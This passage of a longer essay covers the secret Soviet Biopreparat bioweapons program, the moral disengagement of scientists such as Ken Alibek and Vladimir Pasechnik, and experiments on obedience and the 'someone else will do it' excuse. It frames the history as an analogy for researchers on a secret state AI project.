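In the 1970s and 1980s, security officers told Soviet biologists that the United States had a hidden germ weapons program, but it had given up its program in 1969. The nuclear weapons designers at Livermore, by contrast, had a rival with real warheads. The Soviet biological program was secret and broke a treaty that the Soviet government had signed. Of the historical cases, it is the closest to a state AI project run secretly in violation of a treaty.

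The program's best-known insider is Ken Alibek, a physician and army colonel from Kazakhstan who became its second-ranking civilian administrator and left for the United States in 1992. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) tells his story from his student days to his defection. Ludgate (2012) notes in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that secrecy left historians with few primary sources, many of them flawed. The history he reviewed, by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, draws on interviews with former weapons scientists and provides the best check on the memoirs.

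### A treaty and a hidden agency

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the convention, which did not provide for inspections.

By 1972 Soviet leaders had already decided to expand their program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top-secret 1971 edict ordering the creation of Biopreparat. This agency made vaccines and antibiotics, and outsiders thought it was a civilian enterprise, but it also developed weapons for the army. By the end of the 1980s it had about forty sites. Alibek wrote that about a dozen worked only on weapons,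 while many others mixed military and medical work.

Zilinskas credits the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who wanted money for modern genetics. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed the subject for decades, and Soviet biology was far behind. Ovchinnikov apparently persuaded the leadership that the Americans were likely to turn genetic engineering into weapons. According to a possibly apocryphal story, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in weapons. If they were right, he first used the American threat to get laboratories funded, and scientists heard it only later as the reason for working in them.

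### Cover stories for the staff

Biopreparat had cover stories, which it called legends, for its own employees as well as for foreigners. Presentation slides on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, published by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, describe three levels of knowledge. Employees at the lowest level were told that their institute did civilian work, some of which was real. Others were told that it secretly studied defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

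A person who honestly believes he is developing defenses has no harmful conduct to justify, so he has no need to disengage. These numbers would seem to put nearly everyone in that position, but Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who headed Biopreparat's research council, did not think the legends fooled many people. According to the slides, he said that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could fail to understand what the work was for. If he was right, the legends mostly gave people something acceptable to say to others and perhaps to themselves.

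Domaradskij described the work in his own terms in his memoir *Biowarrior*. The writer Wendy Orent, who met him, reports some of these descriptions in the book chapter *Return to Obolensk* (Powell's Books). He insisted that he and a colleague had thought of themselves as creating "strains, not weapons," and remarked that the only cannons he had ever seen were in museums. This was partly true, because the army decided how to load and use what Biopreparat developed. But a strain bred to defeat medical treatment has an obvious purpose, and he had admitted that everyone understood it. "Strains, not weapons" is a euphemism that also minimizes his part in any harm, and it resembles Fieser's distinction between the inventor of napalm and its users.

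Domaradskij also rejected the idea that one weapon is more humane than another. This puts germ weapons on the same moral level as guns and bombs, an advantageous comparison, though a more modest one than Haber's claim that gas was kinder than steel. None of these remarks depends on an American program. A bookseller's description on Alibris says that Domaradskij called himself an "inconvenient man" and often clashed with officials, but he did the research anyway.

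### "We believe that the Americans are lying"

Alibek, newly commissioned and in his twenties, arrived at a Biopreparat plant in Omutninsk in the summer of 1975. KGB officers gave the recruits forms stating that they would do secret research for defensive purposes, then called them in one by one. The officer who saw Alibek told him that the Soviet Union had signed an international treaty banning biological weapons. The United States had signed it too, the officer said, "and we believe that the Americans are lying."

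Alibek replied that he believed it as well, and by his own account he was sincere. Teachers and officers had taught him since childhood that the capitalist countries wanted to destroy the Soviet Union, so he readily accepted that "our own survival depended on matching their duplicity." The interview lasted five minutes. He wrote that no official raised an ethical question with him again in his career.

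The officer's claim offered a moral justification for the work by giving it a defensive purpose, and it blamed the Americans for the breach of the treaty. Haber had answered Hahn's legal objection similarly, saying that the French were already using gas. The claim also made secrecy look necessary, since a country that admits to cheating gives its rival an excuse to cheat openly. Alibek heard about the treaty and the reason for ignoring it in the same conversation, so he never had to think about the ban on its own.

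Alibek's experience may have been unusual. According to CISSM, scientists at the army's own institutes were told of the treaty, while those at Biopreparat say that they were not. Alibek was an army officer working at Biopreparat, which may explain why his experience differed. Scientists could certainly have been ignorant of the treaty, because *Pravda* announced that it had taken effect but did not print the articles that contain the ban. However, all the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB made the claim about the Americans, and some had found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

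Even if the claim had been true, it would have justified less than the officer implied. The treaty allowed defensive research, so a country that feared American germ weapons could have worked on vaccines. As Zilinskas points out, by hiding its biological weapons the Soviet government also gave up whatever deterrent value they had. Their developers therefore could not argue, as Sakharov could about Soviet hydrogen bombs, that the weapons kept the Americans from attacking.

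The revision test's original threshold of 10% was based on the assumption that building the weapon averts the whole loss. If a hidden arsenal averts only a tenth of it, the chance of an American program would have to exceed 100% to justify building one. Under these invented numbers, even proof that the Americans were cheating would not have justified Biopreparat.

Few scientists could make such a calculation, because compartmentation kept them from learning how the army meant to use the weapons. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked them to guess the target, a significant proportion named China, even though they had heard for years that the work was a response to the Americans.

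### How Alibek's doubts ended

Alibek accepted the officer's claim on arrival, but his conscience soon began to trouble him. The recruits argued constantly in the town's only restaurant about what they were training to do. Some were proud to share a state secret, and others found the idea of turning diseases into weapons repellent. His friend Vladimir Rumyantsev, also a physician, lay on his bed drinking vodka and once exclaimed, "Kan, we're doctors! How can we do this?" Alibek was asking himself the same question and knew that his results could be used to kill people, but he had also discovered that he loved laboratory work.

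About four months into the training, Alibek tried to leave. He traveled five hours by train to post a letter that he hoped the KGB would not read, asking his father, a wounded war veteran, to appeal to the minister of defense, Marshal Grechko, for a transfer. Grechko replied warmly that the son had been chosen for very important work and could not be spared. He made no threat of the kind physicists had faced under Stalin. Alibek felt trapped, but soon he also felt proud and a little flattered. He reasoned that if the minister thought him irreplaceable, "who was I to argue with him?"

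This is displacement of responsibility, brought about more by flattery than by fear. The following year Alibek moved to Siberia, where he and Rumyantsev built a laboratory from hundreds of unopened boxes. The assignment soon made him forget what he called his crisis of conscience. Their first success involved a livestock disease that also infects people. Alibek's father had suffered from it for years and was sometimes in too much pain to move his hands. Alibek mentions this in his memoir, then describes the result as a personal achievement that brought him a promotion.

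Nobody in the group of recruits left. The order of events suggests that the threat from America mattered less to Alibek than its place in his training implies. He believed in the threat throughout the months when he was troubled, and his work, his rank and his opinion of himself changed afterward. He may have exaggerated his early doubts, because he was a defector writing for American readers, and his quotations from Grechko's letter rely on what his father read to him over the telephone. But if he wanted sympathy, he could have told a more flattering story than one in which a marshal's praise settled his doubts.

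By the late 1980s, the harm no longer seemed to occur to Alibek. The staff called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer" and their weapons "products," and Central Committee documents referred to the subject as "Special Problems." The opening chapter of *Biohazard* describes his 1988 meeting with three colonels to discuss loading disease agents onto giant SS-18 missiles. He wrote that American cities were "abstract concepts" to him at the time, and that he did not remember giving a moment's thought to the fact that they had just sketched "a plan to kill millions of people."

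### Disputed scenes in *Biohazard*

The meeting about the missiles may not have happened as Alibek described it. According to the CISSM slides, the SS-18 never carried biological weapons, Alibek did not mention a biological SS-18 when American officials first debriefed him, and American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Work on such a weapon had begun in the 1970s and stalled, although Alibek wrote that nobody had considered the idea before 1988.

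The slides also call Alibek's allegation about the Battle of Stalingrad spurious. As a medical student in 1973, he studied an outbreak of disease among German troops in 1942 and concluded that the Red Army had caused it deliberately. The case for using any weapon against an enemy that threatened annihilation then seemed to him "irrefutable," and he became fascinated by disease as an instrument of war.

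These errors matter less for the Stalingrad story, because a student can draw a sincere moral conclusion from an event that never took place. The story may still be good evidence of what Alibek believed. If so, he would have had a justification for biological warfare two years before the KGB officer gave him another, and it concerned a real war for survival rather than a treaty violation. The scene with the colonels is supposed to report what he was thinking at one particular meeting, so it is weak evidence if the meeting was about something else.

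Alibek also had a motive to make the program look more dangerous than it was. He was working for an American biotechnology company when he wrote the book, in which he argued that defenses against biological weapons were dangerously inadequate. His claims about weapons therefore warrant more caution than his claims about his own career, since this motive gave him no obvious reason to invent the train journey to post a letter or his pleasure in Grechko's reply.

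### A belief that nobody inside could check

The story of an American biological weapons program was true until November 1969. The United States had developed such weapons for a quarter of a century, and in 1967 Soviet leaders issued a secret decree in response to what they saw as an extensive American effort. Almost nothing that people at Biopreparat later saw or heard could persuade them that the American program had ended.

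American openness did not help much. In August 1972 the Soviet minister of health led a small group around former weapons buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which Nixon had turned over to cancer researchers. The conversion had hardly begun, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe a word of Nixon's announcement. They noticed that a US Army medical unit remained at Fort Detrick and seemed to grow every year. The unit worked on defense, but Biopreparat's staff thought it must be hiding its real purpose, because Biopreparat hid its own. They also knew that some prominent Americans suspected their own government.

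American intelligence may have made matters worse. In the 1960s, agents passed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons. According to the CISSM slides, after Nixon's announcement the agents also claimed that the United States was keeping a secret offensive program, and they continued the deception until mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But according to the slides, no available Politburo document mentions the deception, and no former insider had heard of it. If the deception worked, the KGB officer at Omutninsk was repeating a claim that the Americans had wanted Moscow to believe.

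A little probability shows why silence did not correct the belief. Suppose a Soviet scientist thinks it 80% likely that the Americans have a hidden program, and supposes that he would have heard nothing about it nine times out of ten. After hearing nothing, his estimate should be

0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 78%.

His estimate has barely moved, and his reasoning is sound. It should fall to about 29% if inspectors with a 90% chance of finding such a program found nothing. The people at Biopreparat who cared about the answer could not send inspectors, read foreign intelligence or ask an American colleague. The KGB supplied the claim and controlled nearly all the evidence that could have refuted it. According to the slides, its officers never presented any evidence at their briefings.

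Secrecy also kept Soviet officials from correcting one another. Alibek sat on a commission that helped the Foreign Ministry answer American complaints, though nobody had officially told the ministry that the program existed. When the deputy minister who chaired the commission lost the job, he told the others, "I'm free of all this now," and thanked God. In 1990 his successor, Viktor Karpov, received a draft denial from Alibek and said he knew that "none of what is written here is true." These diplomats had guessed what their government was doing, but they could hardly question the case for a program they were not supposed to know about.

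Few people understood the whole program, even at the top. The slides list four in 1990, including Mikhail Gorbachev. That May, a senior party official sent Gorbachev a memorandum that gave a partly inaccurate description of the Soviet program and said that the United States had one too. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the claim about the United States was false, since they saw the raw reports. If so, some of the people who passed the claim on did not believe it, and the scientists who received it had no way of knowing that.

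### Pasechnik's defection

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected while visiting a French equipment manufacturer. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Alibek and the slides for Zilinskas's own book give the date as October.) Alibek had approved the trip, and Pasechnik's wife was waiting at the Moscow airport for his return. On the last morning a colleague found Pasechnik lying fully dressed on his hotel bed in a room littered with cigarette butts, although he did not smoke. Pasechnik hugged the colleague and said goodbye with a Russian word reserved for long partings.

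He went to Britain and described a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organization, according to the Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. Western governments had suspected such a program for years, but he was the first senior scientist to confirm it. The public first heard of him in January 1993, when The Spectator (1993) reported that the British press had never mentioned his name before.

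Accounts of Vladimir Pasechnik's reasons for defecting are thin and secondhand. According to the online biography *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he grew dissatisfied in the mid-1980s and in 1988 began planning to defect. He reportedly told his British handlers, "I couldn't sleep at night, thinking about what we were doing." Alibek, however, attributed the defection to a midlife crisis. He recalled that at their last meeting Pasechnik had said he was 51, would soon have to retire, and did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted to.

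Pasechnik had good reason to stress his conscience to the government sheltering him, and a colleague he had embarrassed had good reason to look for a pettier motive. Both accounts could be true, because a man who asks what he has accomplished may not like the answer. The defection itself is better evidence than either account, because Pasechnik gave up a directorship and ran a serious risk. At a meeting a few weeks later, one of Alibek's colleagues proposed killing him. A KGB colonel cut the discussion short, which Alibek took to mean that the KGB did not need advice from amateurs.

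Pasechnik worked behind the same cover stories as everyone else and had a large budget and a high rank, but his self-sanctions apparently returned. This is evidence that disengagement mechanisms can fail even in a closed program. The revision test can't be applied to him because it is unclear whether he had stopped believing in an American program or had decided that the work was wrong whatever the Americans did.

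Until Pasechnik left, no scientist or technician had defected from Biopreparat in about fifteen years. This does not show that the others had clear consciences, because few of them could travel abroad, and Pasechnik himself seems to have waited at least a year for his chance.

### The inspection visits of 1991

The defection forced Alibek to think about the Americans in practical terms. Early in 1990 he met two generals from the intelligence services and asked for everything they could learn about American biological weapons. He had begun to doubt that the Americans had a large program to hide, because they kept demanding access to Soviet laboratories even though they must have known that Moscow would demand the same in return.

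A few weeks later the generals came back with a handful of sites that had been inactive for years. Alibek wondered whether they had orders to keep information from him. But he knew that the chairman of the KGB wanted to close the Soviet production lines and so force the Americans to open their own facilities, which gave the KGB good reason to look hard. He was shaken, but he still found it "impossible to believe" that the Americans had no program.

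In January 1991 American and British inspectors visited four Biopreparat institutes, reluctantly hosted by Alibek. His staff wasted time on long speeches and lunches. In a dark room where explosive tests had taken place, a scientist told the visitors that the light bulb was out and tried to grab a flashlight from one of them. PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* quotes Alibek as saying that he had strongly supported the program and saw the deception as his duty. By 1991 his support had weakened, but he still enjoyed lying to foreigners for his country.

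That December he joined a thirteen-member Soviet delegation to the United States. Before they left, an intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs and pointed out a large round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber. General Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told one of them to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons."

At first the Americans did not know which building the visitors meant. It held a heap of gray powder, which a Soviet colonel tasted and found was salt for icy roads. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet program. At a former weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek picked up a dusty notebook with entries from 1973. Another colonel stopped the bus there and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower.

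Alibek had spent years hiding a weapons program and knew what to look for. At first he distrusted the Americans' easy answers, because his own staff had rehearsed theirs so carefully. During the trip he increasingly doubted that an American program existed, but he became convinced that the Americans no longer made biological weapons only after he reached Arkansas, where he talked for several hours with scientists doing medical research in the former weapons plant. He allowed that other sites might exist, but the Soviet side had chosen these four. He concluded that senior officials must have known the truth all along and that "the fiction had been necessary to instill in us a sense of urgency." Some officers who had seen the same buildings were not persuaded. One called the trip "eyewash" and said the Americans were not going to give anything away.

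### Did Alibek reconsider?

Alibek returned to Moscow on 25 December 1991, the day Gorbachev resigned. He left the army on 13 January and Biopreparat soon afterward. The delegation had written a ten-page report, and Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the visit had proved that an American weapons program existed. Alibek called this the last straw and resigned, and Kalinin shouted that he was a traitor.

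The stated reason for the work had been that the Americans were cheating, and Alibek quit within weeks of seeing that they were not. On the dates alone, he passes the revision test, but he had already been moving away from the program for almost two years. In the spring of 1990 he drafted a decree, which Gorbachev signed, to end Biopreparat's offensive work, and that autumn he asked for a job at an institute that also made hospital equipment. His letter of resignation from the army had been in Kalinin's safe since the failed coup of August 1991, four months before he saw Fort Detrick.

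His reasons in 1990 were not mainly moral either. He argued that Pasechnik had exposed the program and that Biopreparat could survive only by giving up its weapons. When he first supported closing the production lines, he reasoned that the agency could keep its research and return to full capacity within three or four months. By 1992 he also had a personal reason to leave. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and he told Kalinin that he had served it loyally and was now free.

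The American visit therefore completed a change that politics, rivalry and Pasechnik had begun. Alibek reconsidered, as Hahn had not in 1918, but he had disregarded good evidence in 1990 and needed to walk through the buildings himself. The generals' empty files should have lowered his estimate considerably, yet he still had about a year of deception ahead of him.

Kalinin had asked for evidence of American weapons before the delegation left, and when the delegation found none, he wrote in a summary that it had. Bandura warned that people who interpret information may bend it toward the policy they favor, and this is one of the plainest examples in the memoirs. The account comes from a man who had quarreled with Kalinin for two years, so it would be worth comparing the summary with the ten pages it was attached to, if the Russian archives ever release them.

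## What surveys and experiments show about threat and distance from harm

Ken Alibek's account of how the alleged American threat affected his conscience depends on his memory and on what he wanted his readers to think. Surveys and experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can ask people the same questions before and after a threat appears, or randomly assign them to different roles and record what they do. But these researchers have mostly studied students and the general public, and none of the studies below tested weapons scientists.

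### Support for force before and after September 11

In September 2001 the psychologists Alfred McAlister, Albert Bandura and Steven Owen were partway through a national telephone survey of Americans' attitudes to military force when terrorists attacked the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Their questions covered moral justifications for lethal force, responsibility for the harm that military campaigns cause, civilian casualties, blame and dehumanization of the enemy. Some people in the sample had answered before the attacks, and the rest answered afterward.

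People who answered after the attacks had higher moral disengagement scores, and people with higher scores more strongly supported immediate strikes on suspected terrorist sanctuaries abroad and the bombing of Iraq. In their 2006 article, the three psychologists reported that moral disengagement "completely mediated" the effect of the attacks. For example, if average support for strikes rose from 50 points out of 100 before the attacks to 65 afterward, complete mediation would mean that the whole 15-point rise went together with the rise in disengagement scores. Two people with the same score would give about the same support whether they were interviewed before or after the attacks.

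Whether this is strong evidence that a threat works by disengaging people's morality depends heavily on what the score measures. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer criticized this survey for counting agreement with the statement about force that prevents more suffering than it causes as disengagement. Their objection also affects the mediation result. Someone who concluded after the attacks that strikes would now save more lives than they would take would agree with the statement more strongly and would also support the strikes. The survey would then show mediation even if that person had only weighed the consequences.

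The problem affects more than one statement. According to *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, most research in this field uses the Peace Test, a scale that measures how far people agree with using force under 15 conditions. Unsurprisingly, people who accept force under many conditions also accept it in a particular case. The review adds that the 2001 survey did not control for confounding variables, so it shows correlation, not causation.

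Some of the questions are less open to the objection. The attacks on New York and Washington gave good evidence that the United States had dangerous enemies, but none about how many civilians an American bombing campaign would kill or whether the enemy was fully human. If people played down civilian deaths more after the attacks than before, reassessing the danger would not explain the change. Separate scores for a war's mission and its execution, a distinction Bandura later drew, would be much better evidence than a single total.

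Questionnaires don't separate the mechanisms well, though. For *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996), Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues gave 799 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 a set of 32 statements, four for each of the eight mechanisms. They found a single general tendency to accept excuses, which accounted for 16.2% of the variation, and no separate groups of answers for the different mechanisms. Linking harm to a worthy purpose and vilifying the victim seemed to contribute most to aggressive and delinquent behavior. This partly supports Bandura's view that justification is especially powerful, but he had not included blame and dehumanization among the most powerful mechanisms. Dahl and Waltzer object to this scale too, because it counts a child as disengaged for agreeing that "it is alright to fight to protect your friends."

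A few experiments deliberately changed how people thought about a conflict. In one by Thomas Gilovich, which Bandura describes, people judged how the United States should respond when a totalitarian country threatened a small nation. They favored more intervention when the crisis was likened to Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, than when it was likened to Vietnam. The similarities were superficial, so they gave people no good reason to choose differently. The experiment is better evidence of distorted judgment than the 2001 survey because no new attack had increased the danger.

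McAlister also presented 73 American university students with contrasting messages about military action. According to *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, persuasive messages changed attitudes for a short time. In another experiment, Karl Aquino and colleagues found that making people more aware of their moral identity tended to neutralize the effect of disengagement. When McAlister and others surveyed people in nine countries, most of those who justified an invasion cited self-defense or the defense of others, and fewer cited revenge. The weapons scientists in the memoirs also preferred defensive reasons. But the participants in these studies were all giving opinions about what their governments should do, and did not have to do any of it themselves.

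### Shared decisions and labels for the victims

Experiments on punishment come closer to measuring how people behave. In 1975 Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson told volunteers that they were supervisors who could punish a group of problem solvers for poor performance with electric shocks, and let them choose the strength of each shock. Nobody received a shock, but the volunteers did not know this. Some volunteers set the punishment individually, while others set it jointly as a team. Some also heard the problem solvers described in humanizing terms, some heard them described in terms suited to animals, and the rest heard no description.

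Volunteers punished people more harshly when responsibility was shared by the group and when the people being punished were dehumanized rather than humanized. Together, the two conditions raised the punishments greatly. Bandura reports that volunteers who were personally responsible for punishing humanized people rarely made excuses and uniformly rejected punishment. Those who shared responsibility for punishing dehumanized people often justified it. Volunteers who excused themselves punished more harshly than those who disapproved of punishment.

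When punishment failed to improve the work, volunteers steeply increased the shocks they gave dehumanized people, taking the failure as further proof that those people deserved it. Volunteers could not bring themselves to treat humanized people harshly, even when shocks were the only way to improve the work and were effective.

It is less clear whether excuses caused the harshness. In their 1996 article, Bandura and colleagues conceded that laboratory studies had "presumed rather than assessed" that people harmed others because they had excused themselves. Volunteers in the shock experiment voiced excuses, but they may have thought of these to explain what they were already doing.

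The results fit some weapons scientists better than others. Nuclear and biological weapons programs had many committees and shared decisions, but their scientists seldom described the enemy as animals and mostly did not describe the victims at all. A designer who thinks in megatons or grams per square meter most closely resembles the experiment's comparison group, the volunteers who had heard no description of the problem solvers.

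### How near the victim is

In his obedience experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram varied the distance between volunteers and the man they were told to shock. An experimenter ordered the volunteers to give the man stronger and stronger shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake. Each version used 40 male volunteers. When the victim was in another room and they could not hear his voice, 65% continued to the strongest shock. When they could hear his protests through the wall, 62.5% did. The figure fell to 40% when he sat in the same room and to 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate to shock him.

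In Milgram's experiments, hearing the victim barely reduced obedience by itself, but obedience fell sharply when he was in the room. This suggests that knowing about the harm restrains people much less than being present does, which fits Otto Hahn's shame at the sight of dying Russians. But three in ten volunteers obeyed even while holding the victim's hand down. Bandura emphasizes that most people refused under those conditions, a result he thinks accounts of the experiments usually neglect.

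Bandura also cites an experiment by Harvey Tilker showing that even a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to restrain people who can't see the harm they do. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes conscientious scientists will restrain themselves. Bandura and colleagues also describe studies in which people who were harming others readily recalled what they had been told about the benefits but were less able to remember the harmful effects.

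Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann (1974) adapted Milgram's experiment to a chain of command in which one person passed on the order and another gave the shock. They found that people obeyed more readily when they only passed on the order. In Bandura's explanation, intermediaries have the easiest position because they neither make the decision nor face the person it hurts.

A weapons designer resembles the person in the middle in both respects, since officials decide to build and use the weapon and soldiers fire it. But unlike someone who only relays an order, a designer makes the harm possible or makes it worse. The designer's role is closer to that of the volunteers in another of Milgram's experiments, who did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch. Of those 40 volunteers, 37 carried on to the end. The young physicist at Sandia who preferred working on microchips to joining a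 design group made much the same distinction between supporting work and direct involvement.

Milgram's experiments resemble weapons work only in part. His volunteers did simple tasks for about an hour while an experimenter urged them on, whereas weapons scientists work creatively for years, often without supervision. A weapon designer's potential victims are also more distant than anyone in these experiments, because they may not exist yet and may never be harmed. Only the gas chemists who went to the front had a role like that of Milgram's volunteers, who operated the shock switches themselves.

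Milgram also tested the effect of colleagues refusing, by having two actors pose as fellow volunteers and quit partway through. Only 4 of 40 real volunteers then continued to the end, which made this one of the strongest influences toward refusal that he found. Secrecy kept Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos from seeing a similar example, because security officers had forbidden him to say why he was leaving. Most of them might not have followed him even if they had known, since they had careers and a war to think about.

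### Someone else will do it anyway

Weapons scientists have often said that the weapon would exist with or without them. Economists call this the replacement excuse and have tested it in experiments with real consequences. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, showed 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a video of mice being gassed and asked whether they would accept €10 in return for the death of a healthy young mouse. The mice at stake were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed, though participants learned this only afterward. The experiment therefore saved many of the mice.

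Of these participants, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Group members chose at the same time, and anyone who agreed to the killing received €10. If even one agreed, all eight mice died. A member who expected someone else to agree could therefore take the money and reason that the mice would die anyway.

The economists repeated the test with a charity. People could keep €10 or give it up so that €15 went to children with cancer. In the groups of eight, one person's choice to keep the money canceled the whole €120 donation. In another version, the members chose one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones had done.

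| Share choosing the money | Alone | In a group, choosing at once | In a group, choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Donation, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

The increases of roughly 13 and 19 percentage points are moderate for individuals, but they greatly changed the outcome. More than 40% of the people in the mouse groups refused the money, yet every mouse in every group died. No group whose members chose simultaneously saved its donation.

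The economists explain the choice with a simple model. Let c be the value that a person places on the lives of the mice, measured in units of €10, and let p be the chance that his own choice decides the matter, which happens only if the other seven all refuse. Refusing costs him one unit and saves the mice with probability p, so someone who cares only about consequences takes the money when

p × c ≤ 1.

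A person who values the mice at €40 refuses €10 to let them die when he decides alone, because his refusal is certain to save them. In a group, he accepts the money once he thinks the chance that everyone else will refuse is 25% or less. He cares about the mice just as much, but he expects his refusal to achieve less. People let the eight mice die for €10 per person, although the economists estimate that they valued the mice at about €71 on average.

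Consistent with the model, participants who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were more likely to agree to the killing. But participants tended to overestimate the chance that their choice would matter. About half put the chance that the other seven would all refuse above 10%, while the refusal rate in the experiment implies a chance of only about 0.2%. In the charity version, 87 uninvolved observers overestimated the odds about as much as the participants did. Falk and colleagues conclude that self-serving beliefs did not play a dominant role.

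The replacement excuse is therefore hard to treat simply as distortion of consequences, because for most of these participants it was true. If anything, they were too hopeful about what a refusal could do, and more of them would have taken the money if they had known the odds. The experiment shows that the excuse changes what people do, but not that they deceived themselves. A reader who still thinks they did wrong has to argue that taking part is wrong even when it makes no difference. Some participants apparently thought so, since 17.9% of those in the mouse groups who were certain that a refusal would save nothing refused anyway.

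In the charity groups, the selfish share rose by another 12.5 points in an unexpected second round, after members learned that someone had destroyed their donation. It hardly changed among people who decided alone. In the groups that chose in turn, about 95% of people took the money once somebody else had done so, compared with about a third of those who could still save the donation. The people who went first behaved much like people deciding alone, and some may have hoped to set an example. Seventeen of the 30 first movers gave up the money, but only two of their groups kept the donation. In the second round, 77% of first movers took the money.

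The situation of a scientist on a secret project falls between these two versions. Like the groups that chose at once, he doesn't know what his counterparts in a rival country have done, but his superiors may tell him that the other side has already started. If he believes them, his situation is much like that of someone who learns that the donation is gone.

The Bonn experiments did not, however, test the stronger form of the replacement argument. The harm in Bonn was the same whoever caused it, whereas in the rival-threat narrative a weapon is supposed to be worse in the enemy's hands than in one's own, so the prospect of being replaced becomes a reason to act as well as an excuse. Falk and colleagues quote a political example from 2016, when the British foreign secretary Boris Johnson defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western suppliers would fill the space without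 the same scruples. The engineer at Los Alamos who reflected that the Russians and Chinese lacked her Christian ethics had reasoned the same way.

### When the excuse loses its force

Other researchers have found that the replacement excuse sometimes has little effect. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments to test whether people behave more selfishly when a competitor could make the profit they forgo. Their data are consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect. In an earlier talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), Bartling said more firmly that people ignored the possibility of replacement when a clear norm condemned the act, and behaved as if only their own conduct mattered.

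In a market experiment by Romagnoli, Ziegler and a colleague, moral restraint disappeared completely when traders could each deal in several units of a harmful good, mainly because of the replacement excuse. Holzmann (2026) reports in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* that participants still endorsed a norm against such trading and then broke it. Traders also came to believe that others were less moral than they were, and some of the damage persisted after the market closed.

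The two findings may be compatible. A norm probably restrains people better when they expect others to keep it, and traders who watch harmful deals go through will soon stop expecting that. If this is right, telling people that the other side is cheating weakens the norm that could have made them resist the excuse. Fritz Haber and Alibek's KGB officer both responded to a treaty by claiming that the other side was cheating.

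Recent German research also suggests that the excuse is weaker than commonly believed. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,369 people representative of the German population. Participants chose between cheaper flights, T-shirts and apples with high carbon emissions and more expensive ones with lower emissions. Choosing the cheaper product could earn them the difference in price, and choosing the other could trigger a donation that reduced emissions. The economists carried out one choice for a randomly chosen fifth of the participants.

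Some participants read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. They chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read nothing. The effect for T-shirts was about the same size but statistically weaker, and the effect for apples was not significant. Another group read only the plain facts, such as that tickets were still available and that other people faced the same decision. In his 2026 dissertation, Holzmann reports that the replacement excuse did not raise selfish choices significantly more than those facts did. The excuse may therefore have worked partly by drawing attention to other buyers, and the justification itself may have added little.

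Another excuse, that the product might otherwise go to waste, had about twice the effect. Participants who read that the seat might stay empty, or that the shirt might be thrown away, were 12.1 points more likely to choose the flight and 11.5 points more likely to choose the cheaper shirt. The effect lasted for one to two weeks in two of the three kinds of purchase. Weapons scientists and officials also used the excuse of avoiding waste, which requires a large past investment but no rival. General Leslie Groves worried in March 1945 that backing out would make a mess of everything, and Andrei Sakharov worked harder so that the prisoners' sacrifices would not have been in vain.

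In another of Holzmann's experiments, a first buyer could leave part of a harmful product unbought, and a second buyer could then take it. Total emissions were higher than in a market with only one buyer, mainly because second buyers took what first buyers had left. First buyers seemed reluctant to buy everything themselves on the expectation that others would replace them. Those who held back were right to do so by their own standards, but they were still replaced, which is consistent with the excuse that someone else will do it anyway.

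These tasks involved a few euros and a few minutes, and nobody's career or country depended on them. Higher stakes could change the result in either direction, because a threat to one's country is a stronger reason to take part, and thousands of possible deaths are a stronger reason to refuse. Skill also matters, because it makes a person harder to replace. Any member of a group in Bonn could replace any other, and a technician at a weapons laboratory is perhaps nearly as easy to replace, but Sakharov, who worked out the principle of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, was not. The excuse that someone else would do the work is least true for the scientists a weapons program most needs, and the experiments do not show whether those scientists use it less.

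## AI researchers and a secret state AI project

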